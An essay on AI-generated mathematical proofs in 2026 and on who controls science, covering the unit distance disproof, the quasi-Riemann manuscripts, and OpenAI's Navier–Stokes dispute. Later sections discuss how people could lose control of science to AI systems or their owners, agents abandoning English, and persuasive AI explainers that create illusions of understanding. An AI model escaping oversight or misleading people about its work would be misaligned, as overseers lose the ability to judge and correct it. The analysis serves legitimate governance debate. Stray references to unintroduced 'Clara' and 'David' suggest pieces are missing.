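The unit distance problem shows how people can come to understand a machine's result. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*.

His best arrangement was a square grid. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², any point well inside the grid has 12 grid points at distance 5, by Pythagoras's theorem. It has 24 at distance √325, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²). If we shrink the grid by a factor of √325, those distances become 1. Bigger grids contain distances shared by more points, but this number grows very slowly with the size of the grid.

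In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is a small positive number that stays fixed as *n* grows. This disproves the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the argument:

1. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The grid is then a number system in which many numbers have the same size.
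2. Replace it with a larger number system, in which each number has 2f whole-number coordinates instead of two. There are f different ways to draw such a system on a plane.
3. Find many numbers whose size is exactly 1 in all f drawings. To do this, form a huge collection of products and sort them into a limited number of classes. At least one class must be crowded, just as 100 letters in seven pigeonholes must put at least 15 in one of them. Ratios taken within the crowded class supply the numbers.
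4. Keep the points that lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every drawing, and use one drawing as the arrangement. Adding a number of size 1 to a point that isn't near the edge gives another point exactly one unit away.
5. Let f grow. The number of points and the number of unit-distance partners per point both grow exponentially with f.

Suppose each increase of 1 in f multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 2. There are then 1,000^f points with about 2^f partners each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, the number of pairs among n points grows like n^1.1, which is faster than Erdős thought possible.

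The real gain is much smaller. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the proof's nine authors, later raised this to 1.014114. Even n^0.014114 reaches 2 only when *n* is about 2 × 10^21. The best known upper limit on the exponent is 4/3, so the problem is still far from solved.

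Alon and colleagues understood the argument well enough to improve it. The model had used many prime numbers in step 3, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The group also traced the argument's main ideas to earlier papers that the AI's text had not properly cited. Sawin explained why specialists had missed the construction. With any one fixed number system, the natural method gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a different system would help. Clara's kind of understanding also includes knowing where an idea stops working, and Sawin worked out why the same approach meets serious obstacles in two related problems, one of them the three-dimensional version.

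The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert missing three yes-or-no hints has only eight combinations to try, but one missing 30 has about a billion. His first hints for the unit distance proof are to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. An expert might need a few more, but he thought the full list was fairly short. A short list is also a good sign that people have found a proof's main ideas.

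### What people did with the idea

By June, Sawin, Thomas Bloom and two others had used number systems of growing size to disprove the sum–product conjecture, which is roughly that a large set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums of two members and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products.

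Other researchers applied related constructions to more distant problems. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) concerns how few values a formula in two variables can take. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) concerns how much two people must tell each other to find out whether one person's point lies on the other's line. In November, *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) applied ideas from both disproofs to a problem in harmonic analysis, the mathematics of waves.

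*One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* (2026) reuses the unit distance construction, which is good evidence of understanding if the standard is being able to apply a result to new cases. But the paper discloses that ChatGPT helped to develop and check the argument, so AI may have done some of the work of applying the construction.

The example was also an easy one. The digested proof takes a few pages and needs only graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought that a slightly longer proof would have been trickier to check. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts could have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. Bloom asked whether people now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes", because the construction brought in number theory but no powerful new geometric tools. The example therefore gives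 little reason to expect equally quick progress with a proof far beyond what any group of people could have found.

### The quasi-Riemann proof

OpenAI's October release included a harder test, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains that mathematicians had previously excluded the zeta function's non-trivial zeros only from a margin at the edge of a strip, and that this margin became thinner with height. The company's model produced a claimed proof that the margin has a fixed width, with no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8 (the full hypothesis requires exactly 1/2). A second manuscript used another method to prove a weaker limit of 11/12.

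A limit of 7/8 means that the error in Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to x grows no faster than about x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis implies a bound of about √x. If x increases 100 million times, x^(7/8) increases ten million times and √x only 10,000 times.

On 19 October Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. kwnorton notes in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that techniques by the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had contributed to the work, and that people had edited the 11/12 manuscript for readability. Both facts helped the experts, and Dunn could read an argument based partly on his own techniques. On 22 October he believed that the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. The 7/8 manuscript was less certain. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman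 constant* (2026), written that month, treats the 7/8 manuscript's claim as an assumption because independent mathematicians had not confirmed it.

Follow-up papers appeared within days. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the limit below 7/8 while keeping OpenAI's exact formulas. Improving a proof's numbers takes less understanding than carrying its idea into another field, since seeing which steps are wasteful may be enough. It is also hard to tell who did the understanding. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), the author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol produced the first proof, and the author then improved it.

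Six weeks after the release, Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis made the 7/8 limit for the zeta function obsolete. The method remained useful to people who had learned it, because it also covers the Hecke L-functions of another number system, which Alpöge's proof does not include.

Most of the release received much less attention. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) says that a journal would immediately reject most of the manuscripts as unreadable. By mid-October, OpenAI had withdrawn at least three manuscripts and corrected 12. An advisory group of mathematicians called the release only the beginning of human understanding.

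### Whether better science has to be harder to follow

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter fears that AI systems will express their discoveries in concepts that don't match human ones. He argues that machine scientists will have no intrinsic reason to use our categories, just as superhuman chess engines have no intrinsic reason to explain their moves. He adds that AI systems that relied on computing power have repeatedly outperformed those built around human knowledge, so breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility. Communities of agents could also develop their own conventions. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, some agents stopped using English.

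The history of AI suggests that machines do worse when they are made to search the way people do, but people may still be able to follow what machines find. OpenAI's model looked for a unit distance counterexample where most experts would not have bothered to look, yet Arul Shankar, who helped write the simplified version, called the result a very "human" proof.

Some evidence suggests that AI proofs are drifting away from human style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) measured how far back proofs reach for the propositions they cite. The average distance was 111.2 for AI proofs and 86.3 for human ones, about 29% more, because the AI tended to build arguments from basic facts instead of later, more established results. The difference also became more common as the propositions became more complex. According to the paper, such proofs will probably be harder to read, but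 the distance doesn't measure readability, and a beginner who hasn't learned the later results might prefer them.

Chess is a more hopeful example. Carter says top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study engine analysis, even though they can't fully understand many of the engines' moves. Better training and more practice may explain part of the improvement. Players can also find good moves without being able to explain them, though choosing well in unfamiliar positions suggests some understanding.

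Carter's claim that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret is too strong. Millions of people have taken his own example, the diabetes drug metformin, over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. He replies that metformin came from a long chain of human experiments. But doctors need to know a drug's dose, its side effects and which patients benefit, and they can learn these from clinical trials in the same way whether a person or a machine proposed the drug.

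Understanding is valuable in cases that trials have not covered. Twenty drugs can be combined in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far too many to test in separate trials. A pharmacologist who knows how each drug works can predict which combinations are likely to be dangerous.

### Explanations by machines

Carter proposes a "translation layer" of AI systems that specialise in explaining other systems' discoveries. Machines could probably do much of this work, since they already help mathematicians shorten and rewrite proofs. It is harder to know whether a simplified explanation is faithful to the original.

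In mathematics, the explanation only has to give a correct reason why the result is true. It can use a completely different proof and needn't describe how the machine found the result. Lean can check the explanation if someone writes out every step, but a short explanation leaves out most of the steps and may be wrong about which ideas matter.

One way to test an explanation of a result is to remove the idea it treats as essential and see whether the result still holds. In the usual explanation of the sum–product counterexample, the number systems have to keep growing. Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that constructions of the same kind always fail to give a counterexample in a single fixed system, so the growth was essential.

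Outside mathematics, people may have to explain a prediction when all they have is the model that made it. Suppose a model predicts which patients will respond to a drug, and a simple rule based on age and weight gives the same answer for 95 of 100 patients. Despite this high agreement, the five exceptions could be the five patients with kidney disease, in which case a doctor who relied on the rule would be wrong about the model's prediction for every one of them.

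The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett have warned that AI could give scientists illusions of understanding, which would put them in David's position. The risk is greater when the explainer is persuasive. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Training explaining systems on readers' ratings would reward whatever explanations felt clear.

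A better test of an explanation would be what its readers can do afterwards. A mathematician could read a machine's account of a theorem, then judge whether each of 20 altered versions of the theorem is true. Half would be true, and the account would mention none of them. Someone who guessed would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be evidence that she had learned something. If a group of readers rated the account highly but scored poorly, that would show they only thought they understood it.

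The quiz needs a trustworthy answer key. Mathematicians could get one from a proof assistant, and biologists could often get one from experiments. For a theory that no feasible experiment can test, such as a quantum theory of gravity, the key might have to come from the machine that wrote the explanation. Physicists could then get full marks after learning only to agree with the machine.

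## Who controls science now

People who can't follow a machine's proof can still decide whether to publish it, pay for more like it or ignore it. Control over science consists of at least six kinds of decision:

1. Which questions to ask
2. Who gets money, computing power and laboratories
3. How to do the work
4. What counts as established
5. What to publish, and when
6. How to use the results

A person has nominal control over a decision if she has the formal right to make it. She has effective control if she can also judge what she is deciding, refuse it and change its course. Four questions test for this:

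- Can she judge the proposal with the knowledge and time she has?
- Can she refuse it at a bearable cost?
- Can she get a second opinion from someone who doesn't share the proposer's errors or interests?
- Can she change course later if the decision turns out badly?

Few people meet every condition for control. A patient can refuse an operation or ask another surgeon, so she has a good deal of control over whether it happens. She has very little control over how it is done, because she usually can't judge the surgeon's technique or undo the operation afterwards.

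### A director with 200 plans a day

Suppose the director of a drug laboratory must approve every experiment. When her staff wrote the plans, she received eight a day and could spend an hour on each. An AI system now writes 200 a day. Her authority hasn't changed, but in an eight-hour day she has only 2.4 minutes for each plan.

She now does badly on all four questions. If ten of the 200 plans have a serious flaw and a quick reading reveals one flaw in five, she stops two and approves the other eight. She can refuse any single plan, but if she refused half of them, her robots would stand idle and her funders would ask why. The obvious source of a second opinion is another copy of the same AI system, which would probably miss the same flaws. If she stops an experiment after it has started, she can't recover the tissue samples it has already used.

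The head of a laboratory where an AI system proposes 200 plans a day would have more control over the laboratory if she stopped approving plans one at a time. Ordinary software could block any plan that costs more than $5,000 or uses scarce samples. She could then pick 16 of the day's plans at random and spend half an hour on each. If ten of the 200 are flawed, the 16 have a 57% chance of including at least one, and over five days the chance is about 99%. Most flawed plans would still go ahead, but she would learn roughly how common they were and could suspend the system if they became more common.

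The director could also lose control to other people. Suppose the company that supplies the system changes it to favour experiments that use a business partner's chemicals. She may notice only that the plans look different. People still make the important choices, but some of them are now managers who have never seen her laboratory. The open conflicts over control in mathematics in 2026 were of this kind.

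### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute's problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, the institute's official wording allows four kinds of answer, two of which permit a smooth outside force. Mathematicians often start with the Euler equations, which leave out friction.

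Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years studying flows with an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method as an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved flow, that together produce the breakdown. Each layer needs a small force, and the difficulty is keeping the sum of these forces smooth.

In a simplified example, the force in layer k is a wave with frequency 10^k and height 10^(−3k). Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so after three derivatives every layer has a height of 1 and the sum of the layers no longer converges. If the heights shrink as fast as 10^(−k²), the sum still converges after any number of derivatives, so the force is smooth.

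| Who | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 | Euler | Rough |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, August 2026 | Euler | Smooth |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Euler | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| Nobody yet | Navier–Stokes | None |

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who did this work in his spare time, had a Lean-checked proof for Euler by 22 August. They planned to make it readable before publishing, but Buckmaster posted three rough papers just before midnight on 7 September. He apologised for their quality and said OpenAI had forced him to publish early. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result about 12 hours later.

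Buckmaster says OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing about his work, and used the same broad approach, which "almost nobody" else was pursuing. He and Alpöge had been entering their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Perfil's *Un importante matemático denunció que OpenAI se apropió, sin permiso* reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts and got no answer. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the OpenAI effort, twice asked him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. But he wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was accusing nobody.

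Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and wrote that he had contacted Alpöge with the best intentions, to coordinate the two releases. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) agrees that the work began on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI says it then tried every open Millennium problem and gave the different versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups of agents. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. OpenAI believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to announce the results together and recognise the pair's priority. It does recognise their priority for Euler with a smooth force.

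The similar approach is weak evidence that OpenAI copied. A company that tried all four versions of the problem in the Clay Institute's wording would try the two that include a force. The earlier papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's result for Euler also needs no force, so the agents did not simply repeat the pair's proof.

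The question about training data is harder to settle because only OpenAI can inspect the data. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

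Even to an honest competitor, the rumour would have suggested that current models could solve problems of this kind, so spending a few million dollars on them might pay off. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that OpenAI broke the norms of academic mathematics by outspending a researcher with promising early results. If everyone did this, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish.

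Scientists have raced each other for centuries, and anyone may work on a public problem, but OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge were still free to publish whenever they liked, but waiting a few more weeks would have risked their priority. Terence Tao agreed that events had forced them to release the papers early. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), Tao also called solving such problems only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The early release took away some of the time the pair had set aside for that goal.

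OpenAI's staff had much more control over the work, but not over its details. They chose the problems, moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, between eight and nine a second, which is too many for a person to read. The staff used Codex to pick out the most useful ideas from each group of agents, so their decisions relied partly on an AI system's summary of other AI systems' work.

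### OpenAI's October release

Later in September, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but didn't say which ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians complained about the lack of proofs.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was also created that month. It urged AI companies to publish their results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid turning them into marketing. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* calls the panel independent but also says OpenAI formed it.

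OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October and had withdrawn three by the next day because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. These form 372 families, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A family can contain a main result, alternative proofs of it and its consequences. Reported totals slightly above 700 are probably counts of manuscripts, and those in the 370s are probably counts of families or main results.

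About 42% of the main results had a formal proof when Techno-Science reported on the release. If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a formal proof and about 216 depended entirely on human readers to check them.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The 372 families suggest a success rate of roughly 9%, though one family may answer several problems and the company may have left out minor successes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the release included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, and that OpenAI promised to pay for workshops on the major results. The company didn't publish the prompts or name the model, so it took only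 part of the panel's advice. The panel did not endorse the results, but it had no power to delay the release or demand the prompts.

Mathematicians admired some of the results but disliked how OpenAI had released them. *Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (Ball, 2026) describes a packed meeting at the Royal Society in London in late October. James Maynard called the quasi-Riemann result the most important in analytic number theory for 100 years. Another speaker compared the manuscripts to the undigested notebooks of a mathematical genius. Some complained that OpenAI had left everyone else to make sense of the work. The audience burst into applause when someone accused AI companies of acting in bad faith.

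Their complaint is partly about who chooses the questions. OpenAI's choice of 4,000 problems also affected how specialists spent their autumn. Nobody has to read the company's manuscripts, but a number theorist who ignored a claimed proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis might waste a year on a problem that the model had already solved.

### When to announce the Riemann proof

Alpöge had worked on fluids in a personal capacity, but he asked his employer before announcing the Riemann proof. The proof was finished late on Sunday 15 November. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about "my ability to announce". Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an offering that raised $81 billion. The shares began trading on Thursday, and Alpöge published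 on Friday.

According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect", which he did not specify, and that "our leadership" shared his view of how to proceed. Companies preparing to list in the United States usually restrict public statements that might influence investors, which would explain a delay until after the listing, but neither he nor Anthropic has confirmed this. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the shares were sliding towards their offer price on Friday morning, so a cynic could suspect that the company wanted good news that day. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and the cynical view false, and said he was "unilaterally responsible" for feeling that he couldn't wait.

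His account is plausible, since a company trying to raise its share price would probably have prepared something easier to read than 17 million lines of uncommented code. The five-day delay also did no harm, since the problem was already 167 years old. But a university mathematician with the same proof could have posted it on Sunday night without asking anyone. Anthropic's managers had a say in when the proof was announced, and if they had wanted to wait five months, Alpöge would have had to choose between keeping his job and announcing the proof sooner.

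### Do AI tools narrow the choice of topics?

Scientists may also change their questions without being told to. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods. When compared with experts' labels, the model's choices had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and included no others.

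They then represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread out.

| Measure | Result for research that used AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Time taken to become a project leader | 1.37 years less |
| Range of topics covered | 4.63% smaller |
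| Engagement among scientists doing follow-up work | 22% lower |

These results suggest a conflict between what helps a scientist's career and what helps science. A young chemist who sees colleagues with AI tools publish three times as much has a strong reason to choose a problem that suits the tools, even if she thinks another problem matters more.

But the study is observational, and scientists did not take up AI at random. If only 20 of a field's 100 topics have enough data for AI methods, papers that use AI will cluster in those 20 even if no scientist has changed topic, and the field will be as broad as before. Scientists who adopted AI early may also have been more ambitious or better funded, in which case they would have published more than others even without it. Most of the papers also predate the agents of 2026, which can work on problems with much less data.

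A lottery would give better evidence. A funding body with 400 qualified applicants for 200 places on an AI programme could draw the winners at random and compare the two groups' topics three years later. Ambition and funding would then be similar in both groups on average, so a narrower range of topics among the winners would probably be an effect of the tools. Until someone runs such a trial, the 4.63% figure is a reason for concern but doesn't show that AI has made science narrower.

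### Who can use the strongest models

The developers' own staff get to use new models first. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the argument. Mathematicians outside the companies could check these results, but they couldn't try either model on their own problems.

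Paying customers can use the released models on the companies' terms. OpenAI said at a news conference that an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. A typical US government grant for one mathematician is a few hundred thousand dollars over three years, so $15 million could support about 50 mathematicians for that long. Buckmaster and Alpöge did remarkably well with the released models, which suggests that scientists can do important work without such a budget, but their success didn't protect them from a competitor who had one.

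Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* explains that OpenAI trains its models on material from individual accounts, including Codex accounts, unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on material from business accounts or from customers who connect their own software to the models. A scientist with an unpublished idea should therefore check which kind of account she has, though she still has to trust the company to follow its own rules.

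Manyika (2026) says in *Introductory Notes* that most frontier AI research and AI-enabled science now takes place in the private sector, often with academic collaborators. He is a senior executive at Google, but his description fits the events of 2026. Private ownership doesn't always restrict use. Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, and Manyika reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used them. But the company chose to share them, and biologists could not have forced it to.

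Public programmes mostly offer computing time. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers time on government and commercial computers since 2024, along with some access to companies' models. In Britain, researchers can apply to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips. They can use it to run open-weight models, which anyone may download and no company can later withdraw.

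A rough calculation suggests that access to public computers is less of an obstacle than access to the models. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. If each chip in Isambard-AI generated 1,000 tokens a second with an open-weight model, the whole machine would produce that many in less than seven hours. The agents would also have to read each other's messages, and no research group gets the whole machine, so a real project might take weeks. But a weaker model might produce 130 billion tokens without finding a proof. To give academics the same opportunities, a public programme would have to negotiate access to unreleased models or train a comparable one itself.

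### Who decides today

People choose the research questions. OpenAI's staff picked the Millennium problems and the other 4,000, and Anthropic's staff told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. A model can therefore influence the direction of research, but people decided whether the result was worth pursuing. Scientists elsewhere can still refuse a fashionable topic, though this does some harm to their careers.

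Governments, universities, charities and companies all fund research. Businesses already paid for roughly three-quarters of research and development in the United States before 2026. Control over the strongest AI models is much more concentrated than funding. A biologist who loses one grant can apply to several other funders, but only a few companies have models that can do what OpenAI's did in September, and she has no right to appeal if they refuse her access.

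People have the least control over how the work is done. In most laboratories, scientists still design the experiments and can question each step. In large runs with thousands of agents, people can set the goal, change the model or stop the run, but the machines make nearly all the small decisions, too many for anyone to read. OpenAI's staff were in much the same position as the director with 200 plans.

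Research communities still decide what counts as established, and they do it fairly well. According to Kakaes in *Transformation*, Alpöge announced in August that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which roughly means that mathematicians can describe every part of it with complex numbers that fit together smoothly. This contradicted an influential 1996 paper. Alpöge's nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, was so unclear that one expert expected it to take a while to check. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI, a rival of the company that makes Claude, then formally proved a version of the statement, and Philip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a clearer account after doing the necessary calculations himself. After these checks, mathematicians now think the 1996 paper was wrong.

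People also have to decide what a result settles. According to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but not the version many experts have in mind, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. The institute will have to decide whether the answer deserves its prize, although OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money.

Company managers mostly control the publication of results from unreleased models. They can release 700 manuscripts in a day, withhold the prompts or wait for a stock market listing. Academic authors and journals still control the publication of most other research, but Buckmaster and Alpöge's experience shows that a faster competitor can leave authors with little real choice about when to publish.

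People have the firmest control over the use of results, at least where the law requires permission. A medicines regulator can consult outside experts, judge a drug by its trials, refuse it, or approve it and withdraw approval later. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a larger trial had found no benefit. The agency could have done the same if a machine had invented the drug. No regulator has to approve a theorem, so anyone can use one as soon as it is published, and a company that finds one can use it before publication.

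## How people could lose control over science, and what might prevent it

People could lose control over science to machines, or to other people who own the machines. The usual argument runs from superior intelligence to lost control in four steps:

1. Machines make discoveries that people can't make.
2. People come to depend on those discoveries.
3. People can't judge which research should come next.
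4. So the machines, or whoever runs them, decide which research comes next.

The claim about discovery is plausible for parts of mathematics but has much less support elsewhere. The start-up Discovered Materials set five open problems in materials science with help from professors, then gave the problems to frontier models. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the agents made little progress, despite having internet access and several days for each problem. A newer model with more computing power might do better, so the test is evidence about present models, not about any lasting limit.

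People can depend on a discovery without depending on the machine that made it. A hospital could go on using a machine-designed antibiotic even if every AI model disappeared. But bacteria become resistant, so hospitals need new antibiotics every few years. If people couldn't find them without machines, some patients might die because people refused a machine's next research plan.

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives a good defence of the claim that people couldn't judge the direction of research. Cohn, a mathematician, argues that people can't work out what they need to know if they lack crucial understanding. For example, a doctor in 1930 who wanted to see soft tissue inside a living patient had no reason to ask for research on atomic nuclei in magnetic fields, which later made MRI scanners possible. People could still judge some research by its outcomes,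 since a government can count cancer deaths without understanding cell biology. That works less well for basic physics, where a useful outcome may take fifty years.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a fourth, that people would lose the means or the wish to refuse. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of his colleagues signed a petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They understood the weapon far better than any politician did, but the army had the bombs, and President Truman probably never saw the petition.

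### Whether institutions can hold out against intelligence

Many critics reply that power lies with institutions, property and laboratories. A machine with a brilliant research plan still needs somebody to pay for electricity and order chemicals. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a similar objection, that the most intelligent people in history have not always been the most powerful. She answers that differences between people may be tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, which could also run as thousands or millions of copies. She adds that humanity has largely imposed its will on other species because of its collective intelligence.

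The comparison with other species is weaker than it looks, because people start with control of the money, the laws and the off switches, and chimpanzees never had comparable control over humans. But institutions act on information, so people could lose control of them without a machine seizing anything. If the same model drafts a research minister's briefing, the laboratory's plan and the auditor's report on both, the minister has little more than nominal control.

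The phrase "or whoever runs them" also covers two different outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first developer of superintelligence keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else, and an "extinction doctrine", in which the developer loses control too. A biologist without access to the system might not notice the difference at first. If the developer keeps control, though, some people still make the decisions, and laws or elections might change who those people are.

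So far the conclusion fits companies better than machines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it applied its strongest model to the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. NPR reports that OpenAI also excluded the pace of its own mathematical research from its advisory group's remit. Rivalry between the two companies therefore influenced that autumn's agenda in mathematics more than any machine's preference did.

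### Losing control gradually

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society through small advances in AI, without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile machine. Economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people to work in them. Scientists have influence for the same reason. Governments have needed physicists to develop new weapons, and those physicists could refuse, resign or warn the public. If machines can do the physics, governments will no longer need the physicists' consent.

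Suppose a research council receives 10,000 applications a year. It first uses AI to remove duplicates, then to summarise applications, and later to rank them. After a few years it also asks the AI to draft next year's priorities, based on which grants led to the most results. Each change saves money, and the council could reverse any of them. But by the tenth year, most applicants tailor their proposals to the AI ranking, and the staff who knew how to run a competition without it have retired.

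The council would find it hard to tell whether it had lost control. If its members overruled the AI ranking in 20% of cases in the first year and 1% in the tenth, the ranking may have improved, or the members may have stopped reading the applications. To find out, the council could secretly add ten seriously flawed applications each year, with high AI scores. A drop from eight caught in the first year to two in the tenth would show that members had stopped judging for themselves.

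Nobody seems to have measured gradual disempowerment across science, so the case for it rests mostly on argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Institutions sometimes interrupt it. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the United States passed a law in 1962 that made manufacturers prove their drugs worked. But a slow loss of judgement might not cause such a scandal, and then there would be no obvious moment to intervene.

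### Doctors who had got used to help

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives their results for 19 experienced doctors.

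| Procedures without AI | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After it arrived | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed. The study also covers only six months in one country. The doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Attention could return within days once they knew they would have no help, whereas a lost skill might take months to rebuild.

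Patients could still benefit overall. If the software raised detection to 34% when it was on, and unaided detection fell from 28% to 22%, overall detection would rise as long as doctors used the software in more than half of procedures. But doctors also need their unaided skill to notice growths that the software misses. Losing the ability to catch a machine's mistakes would be a problem for human control over science even if the machine were always available.

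### The Stadlmann episode

The Polish doctors had learned their skill before the software arrived, but Terence Tao and other mathematicians worry that some people may never get the chance to learn.

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. Nobody has proved it, so mathematicians look for the smallest number N for which they can prove that infinitely many pairs differ by at most N. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that N could be 70 million. By the following year others had reduced this to 246, where it stayed for 12 years.

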